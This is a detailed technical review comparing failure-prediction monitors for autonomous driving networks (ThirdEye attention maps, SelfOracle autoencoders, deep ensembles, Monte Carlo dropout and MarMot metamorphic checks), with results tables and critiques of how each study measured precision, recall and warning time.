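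In bad weather, ThirdEye's advantage came mostly from precision. In the milder weather, for example, ThirdEye's map-change score caught 96% of failures and SelfOracle caught 98%, but 34% of ThirdEye's alarms were right, compared with 23% of SelfOracle's. One second before failures in the milder weather, SelfOracle caught every failure with a precision of 24%. A constant alarm would also have caught every failure, but with at least as many false alarms, so its F3 could not have exceeded 0.76. ThirdEye's map-change score did better, with an F3 of 0.83.

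On the mutants, the gap was mostly in recall, and it widened with longer warning times. SelfOracle caught 97% of the mutants' failures one second ahead, 70% at two seconds and 54% at three, while the map-change score caught 99% or 100% each time. This fits the idea that an image monitor can detect a steering fault only once the car has begun to drift and the view has changed. In one example, a mutant drove straight on at a right-hand bend. ThirdEye's score spiked a few seconds before the car left the road, while SelfOracle's crossed its threshold only afterwards.

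SelfOracle's weakness on mutants also depended on how its scores were smoothed. Its recall was 24% with the mean of each window, as in the original SelfOracle study, but 74% with the maximum. The maximum was better for every ThirdEye score too. Stocco and colleagues had not assumed this, because the maximum reacts faster to a spike but also leads to a higher threshold.

The mutant results may still overstate ThirdEye's performance. The team set the threshold using the healthy network's sunny laps, then applied it to attention maps from the mutants. A mutant has different weights, so its scores could be high all the way round the track, even where it drives well. The team suggests that mutants always have relatively high internal uncertainty, which would explain why recall hardly changed with the warning time. In a real car with a faulty network, engineers would have no healthy copy, so they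 would have to set the threshold from the faulty network's own scores. That threshold might be too high to catch the network's failures.

A monitor that alarms constantly should have low precision, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of where false alarms were counted. One passage says they came from nominal drives, and another says precision was measured in abnormal conditions. If false alarms were counted only in nominal drives by the healthy network, ThirdEye could have sounded its alarm throughout every mutant's lap without lowering its precision.

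### An indirect signal that is slow to compute

Grewal and colleagues object that attention scores are "only a proxy of the true uncertainty". The derivative measures how much the steering angle would change if the image changed slightly, not whether the angle is right. A network that steadily follows the wrong line on the road could therefore produce an ordinary attention map.

The derivative can also be a poor guide to what the network relies on. Woerl (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, describes such a map as a local linear approximation of a complex nonlinear network. Smilkov and colleagues note that a feature can have a strong overall effect but a small derivative. For instance, the edge of the road might be so clear that making it slightly brighter would not change the steering. They add that there is no ground truth for judging a map.

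These objections are more serious when a map is used to explain a steering decision than they are for ThirdEye, which only needs maps to change before failures. But they make it hard to predict which failures ThirdEye will miss. In the earlier *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang linked maps to failure more directly by training a second network to predict the steering network's error from its maps. This requires a correct angle for every training image, and steering error is a poor predictor of whether the car will leave the road.

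Speed is a more practical problem. For every frame, ThirdEye has to run the steering network on 20 noisy copies and then work backwards through the network to get the derivatives for each one. At 10 frames a second, it has 100 milliseconds to do this. The 2022 paper dismisses several other white-box methods as computationally demanding but gives no running times for ThirdEye. Grewal and colleagues later found it to be 105 times slower than deep ensembles. Using fewer noisy copies would make it faster, but the maps would be noisier, and that noise alone could raise the map-change score. Engineers can, however, add ThirdEye without retraining or modifying the steering network.

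## Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout against the earlier monitors

Grewal and colleagues wanted a more direct measure of uncertainty than ThirdEye's attention maps. They tested two methods that collect several steering angles for the same camera image and measure how much they differ. A deep ensemble takes one angle from each of several networks trained separately for the same task. Monte Carlo dropout, which Stocco and Tonella used to choose images for retraining, takes them from repeated runs of a single network. If the angles differ widely, the training data probably did not determine how to steer in that scene.

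### From several angles to one score

Both methods use the variance of the outputs as the score. For M steering angles y₁ to y_M:

μ = (1/M) × Σ y_m

σ² = (1/M) × Σ (y_m − μ)²

Here μ is the mean angle and σ² is the variance.

Suppose five networks receive an image of a sunny bend and return steering angles of 4.0°, 4.5°, 5.0°, 5.5° and 6.0°. The mean is 5°, and the variance, which is the average squared difference from the mean, is 0.5. When snow covers the same bend, the networks return −6°, 1°, 5°, 9° and 16°. The mean is still 5°, so it doesn't reveal the problem, but the variance rises to 54.8. With a variance threshold of 2, only the snowy image sets off an alarm.

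The members of an ensemble usually share an architecture and a set of training images, but start with different random parameters and train on the images in a different order. Each member learns to match the human driver's steering angle on those images, so their predictions are close on similar roads. Their predictions can diverge on a snowy road unlike any in the training images, because training did not constrain them there. Developers can add variety by giving each member a different sample of the data, a different architecture or different training settings. Grewal and colleagues relied on random starting values.

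An ensemble of this kind responds mainly to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. If drivers take a familiar bend at slightly different steering angles, each network learns to predict roughly the average angle, because that minimizes the squared error. The networks' predictions can therefore be very close even though the drivers' angles varied.

Dropout began as a training technique. It switches off a random share of the units at each training step, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally disable it once training ends, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on while the car drives. Suppose the last layer adds contributions of 3°, 2° and −1° from three units to get 4°. A run without the 3° unit returns 1°, and a run without the −1° unit returns 5°. (Real networks also rescale the remaining units to make up for the missing ones.)

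Dropout needs only one trained network, but its runs vary less than the members of an ensemble. Every run uses parts of the same network, so the runs tend to share its mistakes. Switching off units also changes the output a little on familiar roads, so the uncertainty score is informative only when it exceeds this background variation.

### Dropout as a crash warning in 2018

*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018) was an early test of dropout uncertainty in end-to-end driving. The team drove two modified versions of NVIDIA's network in the Udacity simulator at about 15 miles per hour and ran each image through the network 128 times. One version returned a steering angle, as DAVE-2 does, and the other chose among 200 classes, each covering a quarter of a degree.

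A network that chooses among classes gives each class a probability, which makes it possible to calculate a score called mutual information:

mutual information = H(average of the runs' probabilities) − average of H(each run's probabilities)

H is the entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Suppose one run gives all its probability to 5° left and another gives all of it to 5° right. The averaged probabilities are half and half, with an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. Each run has an entropy of 0, so the mutual information is 0.69. This contradiction between the runs points to missing knowledge. If both runs instead split their probability evenly between left and right, the average and the individual runs all have an entropy of 0.69, so the mutual information is 0. The shared even split suggests that either angle might work.

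Michelmore and colleagues checked whether these scores were higher for bad steering angles. On each of 200 images, they drew a straight line from the car in the direction of the predicted angle. If the line left the road within roughly three seconds of travel, they labelled the angle unsafe. The variance of the steering angles had an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.77 for mutual information. The two scores came from different networks, so the gap may partly reflect the networks. The straight line is also a crude test, because a car in a bend steers again on the next frame.

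Mutual information also detected 73% of crashes three seconds ahead, with a false positive rate of 28%. If the monitor gives one verdict every three seconds, that is about 340 false alarms per hour of safe driving. In the first five crashes, the score first crossed its threshold between 3.5 and 7.5 seconds before impact, but with so many false alarms, some of those early crossings may have happened by chance.

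Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) argued in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* that computation and delay make uncertainty estimates a poor fit for predicting failures on the road, and gave the method's 128 runs as an example. They also warned that networks can be wrong with high confidence when conditions change. Michelmore and colleagues had kept up with their simulator on a desktop computer, but the simulator sent only about six images a second.

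### Testing both methods on the ThirdEye recordings

Grewal and colleagues scored both methods on the weather and mutant recordings from the ThirdEye study, in which they counted 265 failures. For dropout, they tried seven rates from 5% to 35% and nine numbers of runs from 2 to 128. They left out rates above 40% because the networks could not complete a lap. For the ensembles, they trained 138 copies of DAVE-2 on sunny images and combined them into 30 ensembles of 2 to 120 networks.

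They split the drives into short windows and kept the maximum score in each. They then fitted a Gamma curve to the scores from sunny laps, as SelfOracle does, and used it to set thresholds at the 95%, 99%, 99.9%, 99.99% and 99.999% confidence levels. A level of 99% means about 1% of sunny windows should set off an alarm. They also matched the window length to each recording's frame rate, which the ThirdEye study had not done.

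The table gives precision (%), recall (%) and F3, averaged over warning times of one, two and three seconds. The results for each monitor are at its best confidence level, which may have helped some monitors more than others. The dropout rate is 5%, and the ThirdEye score is the change between attention maps.

| Monitor | Extreme conditions | Milder weather | Mutants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
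| Ensemble of 50 | 100 / 100 / 1.00 | 91 / 90 / 0.90 | 98 / 93 / 0.93 | 96 / 94 / 0.94 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 42 / 100 / 0.87 | 96 / 92 / 0.93 | 100 / 95 / 0.95 | 79 / 96 / 0.92 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 42 / 100 / 0.87 | 91 / 89 / 0.89 | 100 / 92 / 0.93 | 78 / 94 / 0.90 |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 22 / 96 / 0.71 | 26 / 83 / 0.67 | 63 / 95 / 0.90 | 37 / 92 / 0.76 |
| SelfOracle | 72 / 95 / 0.92 | 44 / 84 / 0.76 | 65 / 57 / 0.57 | 60 / 79 / 0.75 |
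| ThirdEye | 19 / 94 / 0.66 | 12 / 75 / 0.47 | 43 / 95 / 0.84 | 24 / 88 / 0.66 |

The deep ensembles had the highest average F3, and their lead over SelfOracle and ThirdEye was statistically significant. Ensembles of five networks did nearly as well as ensembles of 50, except in extreme conditions.

Dropout and SelfOracle had almost the same average, but dropout did much better on the mutants (0.90 against 0.57) and SelfOracle did much better in extreme conditions (0.92 against 0.71). Dropout's main weakness was false alarms, and extra runs did not reduce them. If the outputs are roughly normally distributed, a variance calculated from 32 runs is typically off by about 25%, and one from 128 runs by about 13%. The extra runs should therefore give a steadier score, but the average F3 fell from 0.76 to 0.74, so noise in the estimate was evidently not the cause of the false alarms.

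All the monitors did worse with longer warning times. These are the average F3 scores:

| Monitor | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| SelfOracle | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| ThirdEye | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The three-second results matter most because Grewal and colleagues consider three seconds enough warning. At three seconds, the 50-network ensemble missed about one failure in six. It still caught every failure in extreme conditions, probably because the simulated weather built up slowly, but in milder weather its recall fell from 100% at two seconds to 70% at three.

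### How many of the alarms were false?

The five-network ensemble raised false alarms in extreme conditions, where its precision was 42%, although Grewal and colleagues write in their abstract that ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms, even with relatively few networks. Its recall in those conditions was 100% at all three warning times. An alarm that was always on would get the same precision and recall if 42% of the windows preceded a failure, and the results table gives no base rate that would rule this out.

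The perfect result for 50 networks is hard to interpret because the paper, like the ThirdEye study, is inconsistent about whether the team counted false alarms in sunny drives or in abnormal ones. If the team used abnormal drives, then 50 networks trained only in sunshine agreed closely through every harmless spell of snow, fog and darkness and disagreed before every failure, which would be remarkable. It seems more likely that the team used only sunny drives, which would leave out any false alarms in bad weather. The choice affects the precision and F3 figures but not recall.

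*Stochasticity in Motion* (2024) supports ranking ensembles above dropout on a different task, predicting vehicle paths in nuScenes, a collection of real driving recordings. The ensembles' uncertainty correlated more strongly with prediction error than dropout's did. But the study measured path-prediction errors, which often do no harm to the car.

### The ensembles had not driven the recorded laps

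SelfOracle and ThirdEye used the DAVE-2 networks from the earlier studies, but Grewal and colleagues had to train new networks for the ensembles and for dropout. They kept only networks that could drive several sunny laps without crashing or leaving the road. For the mutant recordings, these healthy networks therefore scored images collected while a faulty network was driving.

This means the mutant results don't support Grewal and colleagues' conclusion that dropout reflects the uncertainty inside a faulty model. A healthy network's score can respond to a fault in another network only after that network has steered the car somewhere that makes the camera image unfamiliar or hard to steer from. An autoencoder has the same limitation.

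The ensembles still did far better than SelfOracle's autoencoder. Three seconds before the mutants' failures, the five-network ensemble caught 81% of them and SelfOracle caught 41%. A plausible reason is that the right steering angle depends heavily on the car's position in the lane. When the car drifts half a metre, the image may look ordinary enough for an autoencoder to copy well, but each steering network has to output a correction, and those corrections may differ in size.

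A developer could not count on the same result in a real car, because anyone who had five healthy networks would let one of them drive. If the fault came from mislabelled training data, all five members of an ensemble trained on that data would probably learn the same mistake, and they might agree even as the car left the road. Testing this would require ensembles of mutants, with every member trained on the same faulty data.

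### What the two methods cost

Grewal and colleagues timed the monitors on an ordinary desktop processor without using its graphics card:

| Monitor | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 2.5 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 17.7 |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 13.6 |
| Dropout, 128 runs | 46.9 |
| SelfOracle | 12.8 |

Even 128 dropout runs are fast enough for a camera that takes 10 frames a second, so the objection from Mohseni and colleagues doesn't apply to a network as small as DAVE-2 (about 4.7 megabytes). It may well apply to a large driving network that already uses most of the car's computing power, because five copies would need roughly five times the computing power of one.

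The comparison with SelfOracle probably reflects the software more than the methods. Stocco and colleagues measured about 3 milliseconds per image for their autoencoders in 2020. In the 2024 test, SelfOracle also used 27.6 gigabytes of memory, far more than a small autoencoder should need. The 50-network ensemble used 1.37 gigabytes and dropout used 0.635.

Both methods can also add work before the car drives. An ensemble requires training each member separately but no change to the architecture. Dropout requires only one round of training, but the developers may have to add dropout layers and retrain the network, as Grewal and colleagues did. Adding dropout can also make the driving worse. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found that dropout alone lowered the share of simulated drives that reached their goal without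 a collision from 99.29% to 98.50%.

### When disagreement and danger come apart

An alarm based on variance assumes that networks disagree when the car is in danger and agree when it is safe. Neither is guaranteed.

On a bend that needs 12° of steering, five networks might return 1.8°, 1.9°, 2.0°, 2.1° and 2.2°. The mean is 2° and the variance is 0.02, far below the threshold of 2 in the earlier example and lower even than the 0.5 for the sunny bend. Yet all five networks would send the car wide. This could happen if most of the training images came from straight roads and every network learned to steer too little. Adding more networks trained on the same images would not help.

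On a wide, straight road, the networks might return −4°, −2°, 0°, 2° and 4°. The variance is 8, so the monitor raises an alarm. But any of the five angles would be safe for one frame, as long as the next commands corrected it. The car gets a new steering command about every tenth of a second, and at 30 miles per hour, holding a 4° angle for that long moves an ordinary car only about two centimetres sideways. Because Grewal and colleagues keep the maximum score in each window, one frame like this is enough to cause a false alarm.

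In *Evaluating the Robustness of Uncertainty Quantification-Based Misbehavior Predictors for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a program to generate test cases in which the driving network was uncertain but correct, or certain but incorrect. They used these cases to test dropout monitors with three settings in seven simulations. The monitors did well on the original test cases and much worse on the generated ones. The uncertain but correct cases lowered F3 by 18 points.

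That is a large drop, because F3 gives little weight to false alarms. The best dropout monitor in Grewal and colleagues' experiment averaged 37% precision and 92% recall, and a monitor with those figures has an F3 of 0.80. For false alarms alone to lower that to 0.62, precision would have to fall to about 16%, which means going from fewer than two false alarms for each correct one to more than five. But Wu and colleagues searched for hard cases, so their result indicates how badly a dropout monitor can do, and ordinary driving may contain few such cases. They did not test ensembles.

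### How often uncertainty precedes a failure

Marvi and colleagues give a better idea of how often the assumption holds. Their driving network controls simulated cars on maps from Waymo's driving data, using the positions of nearby vehicles and roads instead of camera images. They sorted about 113,000 drives into ten equal groups by dropout uncertainty. The failure rate, which includes collisions, road departures and unfinished drives, rose steadily from 1.01% in the least uncertain group to 14.96% in the most uncertain.

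Uncertainty was therefore a sign of difficulty, but a weak basis for an alarm. If a monitor had flagged the most uncertain tenth of drives, about 85% of its alarms would have been false. Failures of all kinds came to at most about 3.6% of drives, so the monitor would have caught roughly 40% of them and missed the rest. The scores also describe whole drives, so they do not show how much warning a car would have had.

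Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025), in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found a similar proportion of harmless alarms in CARLA, a simulator with city traffic. Their planner is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a driving plan step by step. It produces 128 plans for each moment, and the team used the variance of the planned speeds as the uncertainty score. They inspected the 100 most uncertain moments from about 700,000 frames. Seven involved collisions, nine involved other unsafe behaviour, such as cutting into traffic, and 84 involved neither.

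Most of the 100 moments came while the car was dealing with other traffic. A driver at a junction may reasonably go or wait, and a diffusion model trained on both choices will produce both kinds of plan. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which more training data would not remove. The 128 plans also come from one trained network, so their spread is not the same as disagreement within a deep ensemble. Wintel and colleagues acknowledge that variance cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty and that their score missed some dangerous situations.

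*Centaur* (2025) compared several uncertainty measures on a planner that chooses among candidate paths. The best measure flagged 62.8% of the frames in which the planner would fail, and the remaining 37.2% scored too low to be flagged.

The link between uncertainty and unsafe behaviour looks stronger in drones. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues studied about 5,000 simulated flights around obstacles in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025). They counted a decision as uncertain when the drone's control signals were erratic or contradictory. Across two data sets, 64% to 89% of unsafe states followed uncertain decisions, and 50% to 74% of uncertain decisions led to unsafe states. A drone that keeps changing direction near an obstacle is already flying badly, whereas networks can disagree while the car drives well. The team also designed the flights to be difficult, which increases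 the share of uncertain decisions that lead to unsafe states.

### Acting on the alarm

Wintel and colleagues went beyond replay by making the car brake when the variance of its planned speeds exceeded 0.4. On one set of routes, collisions with vehicles fell from 0.37 to 0.32 per kilometre, and the driving score, which combines progress with penalties for infractions, rose from 76.4 to 78.1. On a busier set, collisions fell from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but the driving score fell from 62.6 to 61.9 because the car ran out of time more often. The driving score varied by about five points between runs, so both changes in it could be due to chance.

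Braking also slows the car, which could reduce collisions by itself. Wintel and colleagues tested this by lowering the car's speed. A large enough reduction improved the driving score about as much as the braking rule did, but more drives ran out of time. This suggests that the rule slowed the car at somewhat better moments than a general speed reduction would.

*Centaur* shows that a better failure detector can lead to worse driving. One version of the system switched to a fallback when uncertainty was high. The uncertainty measure that identified the most failures also triggered the fallback most often, and the car drove worse overall than with a less sensitive measure. Another version updated the planner while driving to reduce its uncertainty. This improved safety while the car still made good progress, but it could not correct mistakes the planner made with high confidence.

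False alarms matter much less in training, where each one wastes only a little computing time. Marvi and colleagues rewarded half of the cars in their training simulations for raising the uncertainty estimates of nearby cars, while the others learned to drive safely among them. Compared with ordinary training without dropout, this raised the share of drives that reached their goal without a collision from 99.29% to 99.41%, and from 97.97% to 99.12% on maps from a different data set. The finished network needs only one run per decision, because the dropout runs happen only during training.

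## MarMot: checking whether steering stays consistent when the image is altered

MarMot alters each camera frame, runs the driving network on the altered copy, and raises an alarm if the new steering angle does not fit the one for the original. It needs only one network, whereas an ensemble compares the angles that several networks give for the same image. In *MARMOT*, Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) tested the method on a small physical rover and in the Udacity simulator. They also monitored faulty networks with ensembles of equally faulty networks, which Grewal and colleagues did not do.

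### Rules that link two outputs

Software testers often have to check programs without knowing the right answer. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.234 can still check a program that calculates it, because the sine of π − 1.234 is the same number. If the program returns two different values, at least one is wrong. A rule like this, which links the outputs for related inputs, is called a metamorphic relation. The right steering angle is often unknown too, but a slightly darker image of the same road should produce about the same angle.

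Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) used metamorphic relations to test steering networks before they drive. Their tool, DeepTest, alters an image, for instance by blurring it or adding rain, and checks the new steering angle. Requiring exactly the same angle would flag many harmless differences, while a loose rule would miss real faults. DeepTest therefore allows an error in proportion to the network's usual one:

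(human angle − angle for altered image)² ≤ λ × mean squared error on the original images

A larger λ makes the rule allow larger deviations in the steering angle. DeepTest found thousands of errors in three networks, including Epoch and Chauffeur. But a car on the road has no human driver's steering angle for comparison, so MarMot uses the network's own angle for the original image instead.

### From altered image to alarm

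MarMot's score u is the gap between the angle that the relation predicts for the altered image and the angle that the network returns:

u = |expected angle − actual angle|

Ayerdi and colleagues tested five alterations. Pixel values and colour saturation run from 0 to 255.

| Alteration | What the software does | Expected steering |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Subtracts 77 from every pixel value | Unchanged |
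| Contrast | Sets every pixel's colour saturation to 50 | Unchanged |
| Noise | Changes each pixel by a random amount of up to 20% | Unchanged |
| Blur | Averages each pixel with its neighbours in a strip of five | Unchanged |
| Mirroring | Swaps left and right | Same angle, opposite direction |

The contrast alteration has a misleading name, since giving every pixel the same low saturation mostly evens out the colours.

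Suppose the network steers 8° to the right on a right-hand bend. In the mirrored image the bend goes left, so the expected angle is −8°. If the network returns −7.5° for the mirrored image, the score is |−8 − (−7.5)| = 0.5. If fog covers the bend and the network returns 8° for the original but −2° for the mirrored image, the score is |−8 − (−2)| = 6.

MarMot smooths the scores by taking a weighted sum of the last ten, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10. The most recent score carries 34% of the weight, compared with 10% in a plain ten-frame average, so a single odd frame has more influence.

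Ayerdi and colleagues set the threshold 10% above the highest smoothed score from seven safe laps. They could not use SelfOracle's method because some monitors' scores did not follow any standard probability distribution. Their method is simple, but one unusual frame in those laps can raise the threshold for every later drive, and an engineer cannot choose a false alarm rate in advance.

### Which alterations are fair

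The car never acts on the altered image, so a mistake on that image does no harm by itself. Ayerdi and colleagues argue that the mistake is still a warning sign if the network should be able to handle the altered image. They take their definition of a valid input from Riccio and Tonella's *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022), which counts an input as valid if a human expert can recognise it and confidently label it. Ayerdi and colleagues looked through altered images to confirm that the road was still easy to see, and checked that the networks could drive on them in nominal conditions.

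Riccio and Tonella point out that recognisable images can still be unrealistic. Ayerdi and colleagues also want to exclude unrealistic images, and mirrored images may be unrealistic outside a test track, since they show traffic on the wrong side of the street and backwards lettering on the signs. A person can easily tell where the road goes in a mirrored image, but a network trained on ordinary streets has had no training on mirrored ones.

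The expected angle can be wrong even when the image is valid. Mirroring requires a camera in the middle of the car and a task that is the same on both sides. Lane keeping usually qualifies, but overtaking does not, because drivers can usually overtake on only one side. For networks with a memory of earlier frames, such as Chauffeur, the monitor must keep a separate memory for the altered images so that they do not affect the real steering.

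### Why a second run can expose a faulty network

Unlike SelfOracle, MarMot runs the steering network itself, so a fault can show up on a familiar, sunny road.

Suppose a fault shifts every steering command 3° to the right. On the same bend, the network returns 11° instead of 8° for the original image and −5° instead of −8° for the mirrored copy. The expected angle for the mirrored copy is −11°, so the score is 6, twice the bias. Darkening the image would not reveal the fault, because the network would return 11° for both the original and the darkened copy.

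Mirroring the image doesn't reveal faults that affect left and right turns equally. For example, a network that steers only half as far as it should might return 4° for a bend that needs 8°, and −4° for the mirrored image. The two angles cancel, so the score is 0 even though the car runs wide. Ayerdi and colleagues acknowledge that a network can satisfy a metamorphic relation and still be wrong.

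### The rover experiment

The team used a LeoRover, a four-wheeled robot with a top speed of about 0.4 metres per second, which followed a road marked with coloured tape on a white laboratory floor. Its network was trained on about 13,300 images from two other circuits. The healthy network drove 30 laps on each of the two test circuits without leaving the road. Circuit 1 had more and sharper bends, while Circuit 2 had gaps in the tape and an extra line inside the track. The team counted a failure when both front wheels had crossed the tape and the camera could no longer see it.

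Ayerdi and colleagues caused failures in three ways:

- **Image filters.** After 20 seconds of ordinary driving, software applied one of 13 effects, such as fog, blur or compression, to every image. This gave 52 recordings per circuit.
- **Changes to the surroundings.** The team covered the tape, placed obstacles, shone a torch, darkened the room, or added a fork or an intersection. This gave nine recordings per circuit.
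- **Mutants.** The team trained networks with the wrong learning rate, with noisy images, or with random steering angles for 15% or 20% of the images. This gave 30 recordings per circuit.

The baselines were SelfOracle with four kinds of autoencoder, an ensemble of ten networks, and dropout with 16 runs per image. Each cell gives the percentage of failures caught on circuit 1 and circuit 2:

| Monitor | Filters | Surroundings | Mutants |
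|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, mirroring | 35 / 65 | 44 / 56 | 100 / 100 |
| MarMot, brightness | 15 / 33 | 33 / 33 | 83 / 83 |
| MarMot, contrast | 6 / 4 | 22 / 33 | 77 / 77 |
| MarMot, noise | 6 / 8 | 22 / 0 | 83 / 83 |
| MarMot, blur | 4 / 12 | 0 / 22 | 83 / 83 |
| SelfOracle, convolutional | 17 / 27 | 18 / 11 | 12 / 9 |
| SelfOracle, variational | 9 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 31 / 37 | 11 / 11 | 53 / 33 |
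| Dropout, 16 runs | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 50 / 33 |

Mirroring caught the most failures of every kind. In safe laps, it raised no false alarms on circuit 1 and three on circuit 2, a published rate of 10%. The ensemble's false-alarm rates were 7% on circuit 1 and 3% on circuit 2. The results for changed surroundings are the least certain because they come from only nine recordings, so 44% and 56% represent four and five failures.

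The mutant results fit the idea that mirroring exposes faults that cancel out under the other alterations. Brightness, noise and blur each caught 25 of the 30 mutant recordings on each circuit, with an AUROC of 0.833, which is 25/30. Both figures can hold only if the five missed recordings scored below every safe lap. Each mutant setting contributed five recordings, so the five missed ones may all come from one setting whose training collapsed, leaving a network that returns nearly the same angle for any image. Such a network would score close to 0 under brightness, noise and blur, but about twice its angle under mirroring.

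Grewal and colleagues' ensemble of five healthy networks caught over 90% of the failures that mutants caused in the simulator. Ayerdi and colleagues built each ensemble from ten copies of a mutant, all trained with the same kind of fault, and these ensembles caught 53% of the failures on one circuit and 33% on the other. The vehicles and thresholds also differed, but the drop is what one would expect if ensemble members learn the same mistake.

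The threshold accounts for some of the low recall. Dropout caught no external anomalies, but its AUROC on circuit 2's filters was 0.735, so its scores were still informative. On the same recordings, the ensemble had a higher AUROC than mirroring (0.848 against 0.776), even though mirroring caught 65% of the failures and the ensemble only 37%. With a better threshold, the ensemble might have outperformed mirroring.

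SelfOracle may have been at a disadvantage because its autoencoders were trained on different circuits from those in the test, so even safe laps could produce large reconstruction errors and raise the threshold. In the 2020 experiment, training and testing used the same tracks.

### The simulator results

Ayerdi and colleagues then tested the monitors on 31 drives in altered weather or light and 18 drives by mutants from the ThirdEye study. They counted a failure only if the car had stayed on the road for at least 100 frames beforehand, which left 65 failures in the altered conditions and 180 by mutants. An alarm at any time in the stretch before a failure counted as correct. They had only ten stretches of safe driving for measuring false alarms.

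| Monitor | Weather and light failures caught | Mutant failures caught | False alarms in ten safe stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, mirroring | 54% | 43% | 2 |
| MarMot, contrast | 17% | 88% | 2 |
| MarMot, brightness | 34% | 64% | 1 |
| MarMot, noise | 34% | 64% | 0 |
| MarMot, blur | 0% | 51% | 1 |
| SelfOracle, variational | 100% | 79% | 1.7 |
| SelfOracle, simple | 43% | 7% | 0 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 26% | 22% | 0 |
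| Dropout, 16 runs | 17% | 46% | 2 |

SelfOracle's variational autoencoder caught every external failure, although it had caught only about one in ten on the rover. It also far outperformed the ensemble, whereas Grewal and colleagues ranked the ensemble higher on recordings from the same study. Ayerdi and colleagues suggest that the kind of image or anomaly may explain why different autoencoders did best in the two settings. The simulated weather also lasted for the whole drive, whereas the rover's anomalies began suddenly.

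Precision and F1 are not very informative here because so few stretches were safe. On the mutants, a monitor that always raised an alarm would have a precision of 95% (180/190) and an F1 of 0.97. That is higher than MarMot's best F1 of 0.93, which no other monitor beat.

The best alteration also differed between the two systems. Mirroring caught every mutant failure on the rover but fewer than half in the simulator, where contrast did best. The headline figures take the best of the five alterations each time, but an engineer would have to choose one before the failures happened. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) uses random anomaly detectors to show how such choices can mislead. By measures based on the ROC curve, a single random attempt rarely came close to the best real detector, but the best of 9 to 11 attempts did so on a quarter of the data series. MarMot had only five alterations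 and their scores were not random, so selection is unlikely to explain 100% recall, though it could easily explain a narrow lead over another monitor.

### Anomalies that caused no failure

Ayerdi and colleagues also recorded the rover with milder filters, smaller changes to its surroundings and less faulty mutants, so that it stayed on the road. Every alarm in these recordings is false. The cells give the percentage of recordings with an alarm on circuits 1 and 2:

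| Monitor | Filters | Surroundings | Mutants |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, mirroring | 50 / 8 | 22 / 44 | 53 / 23 |
| MarMot, brightness | 23 / 0 | 22 / 33 | 23 / 23 |
| SelfOracle, convolutional | 8 / 6 | 16 / 20 | 1 / 16 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 43 / 13 |
| Dropout, 16 runs | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Mirroring caught the most failures but also raised the most false alarms. On circuit 1, it raised an alarm in 50% of the recordings with harmless filters and only 35% of those that ended in failure. This is probably because the harmless recordings lasted longer, about 20 seconds, whereas a harmful filter made the rover leave the track in about seven. If the harmless filters ran throughout, these figures imply a 3.4% chance of a first alarm each second for harmless filters and 6% for harmful ones.

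The mutant results are more encouraging. Mirroring gave every mutant that failed a higher score than every mutant that stayed on the road, an AUROC of 1.000 on both circuits. The ensemble's AUROCs were 0.605 and 0.659. A higher threshold would therefore have separated the two groups perfectly, but Ayerdi and colleagues set the threshold using the healthy network's laps, and those laps don't show how much higher it should be.

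### How early the alarms came

Ayerdi and colleagues also measured AUPRC when alarms had to come earlier. For the rover's filters, every monitor performed much worse when the alarm had to come one or two seconds before the failure. For changes to the surroundings, AUPRC fell to zero when the alarm had to come about six seconds before the failure, because many of the anomalies had not yet begun.

On the rover's mutants, MarMot's results hardly changed even when alarms had to come at least four seconds before a failure, while most baselines declined steadily. The mutants were faulty from the start but drove for about 40 seconds on circuit 1 and 20 seconds on circuit 2 before failing, and an alarm 30 seconds early still counted as correct. The results therefore show that MarMot can detect a faulty network early, but not that its score rises when a failure is near. For a permanent fault, early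 detection may be more useful anyway, since a developer could find the fault on a short test drive.

In the simulator, the monitors' results on mutants were similar at every warning time up to ten seconds. In altered weather and light, SelfOracle's variational autoencoder was best at warning times longer than two seconds. The results of MarMot's brightness, contrast and noise checks, and of the ensemble, worsened faster from about two seconds.

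### Cost on the rover's own computer

Running the driving network once more per frame should take less computation than running ten networks or making 16 dropout runs. Ayerdi and colleagues measured this on the rover without a graphics processor. Fictionlab's *Leo Rover Specification (v1.8)* lists a Raspberry Pi 4B, a small single-board computer, for version 1.8 of the robot, but the MarMot team does not say which version it had.

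Four of the five alterations ran within the 100 milliseconds available per image. The fifth, adding noise, took 169 milliseconds, probably because the software builds a separate array of random values for each image. All the autoencoders ran within the limit, the fastest in 11 milliseconds. The ensemble slightly exceeded it, and dropout took 175 milliseconds.

MarMot was faster than the ensemble but used more of the processor, at 52% to 55% compared with 40% to 45%. Dropout used 74%. Memory use differed little. The team recommends combining mirroring, contrast and noise, which would need three extra runs per frame and a faster version of the noise step. A combined monitor that alarms whenever any of the three does would also raise all their false alarms.

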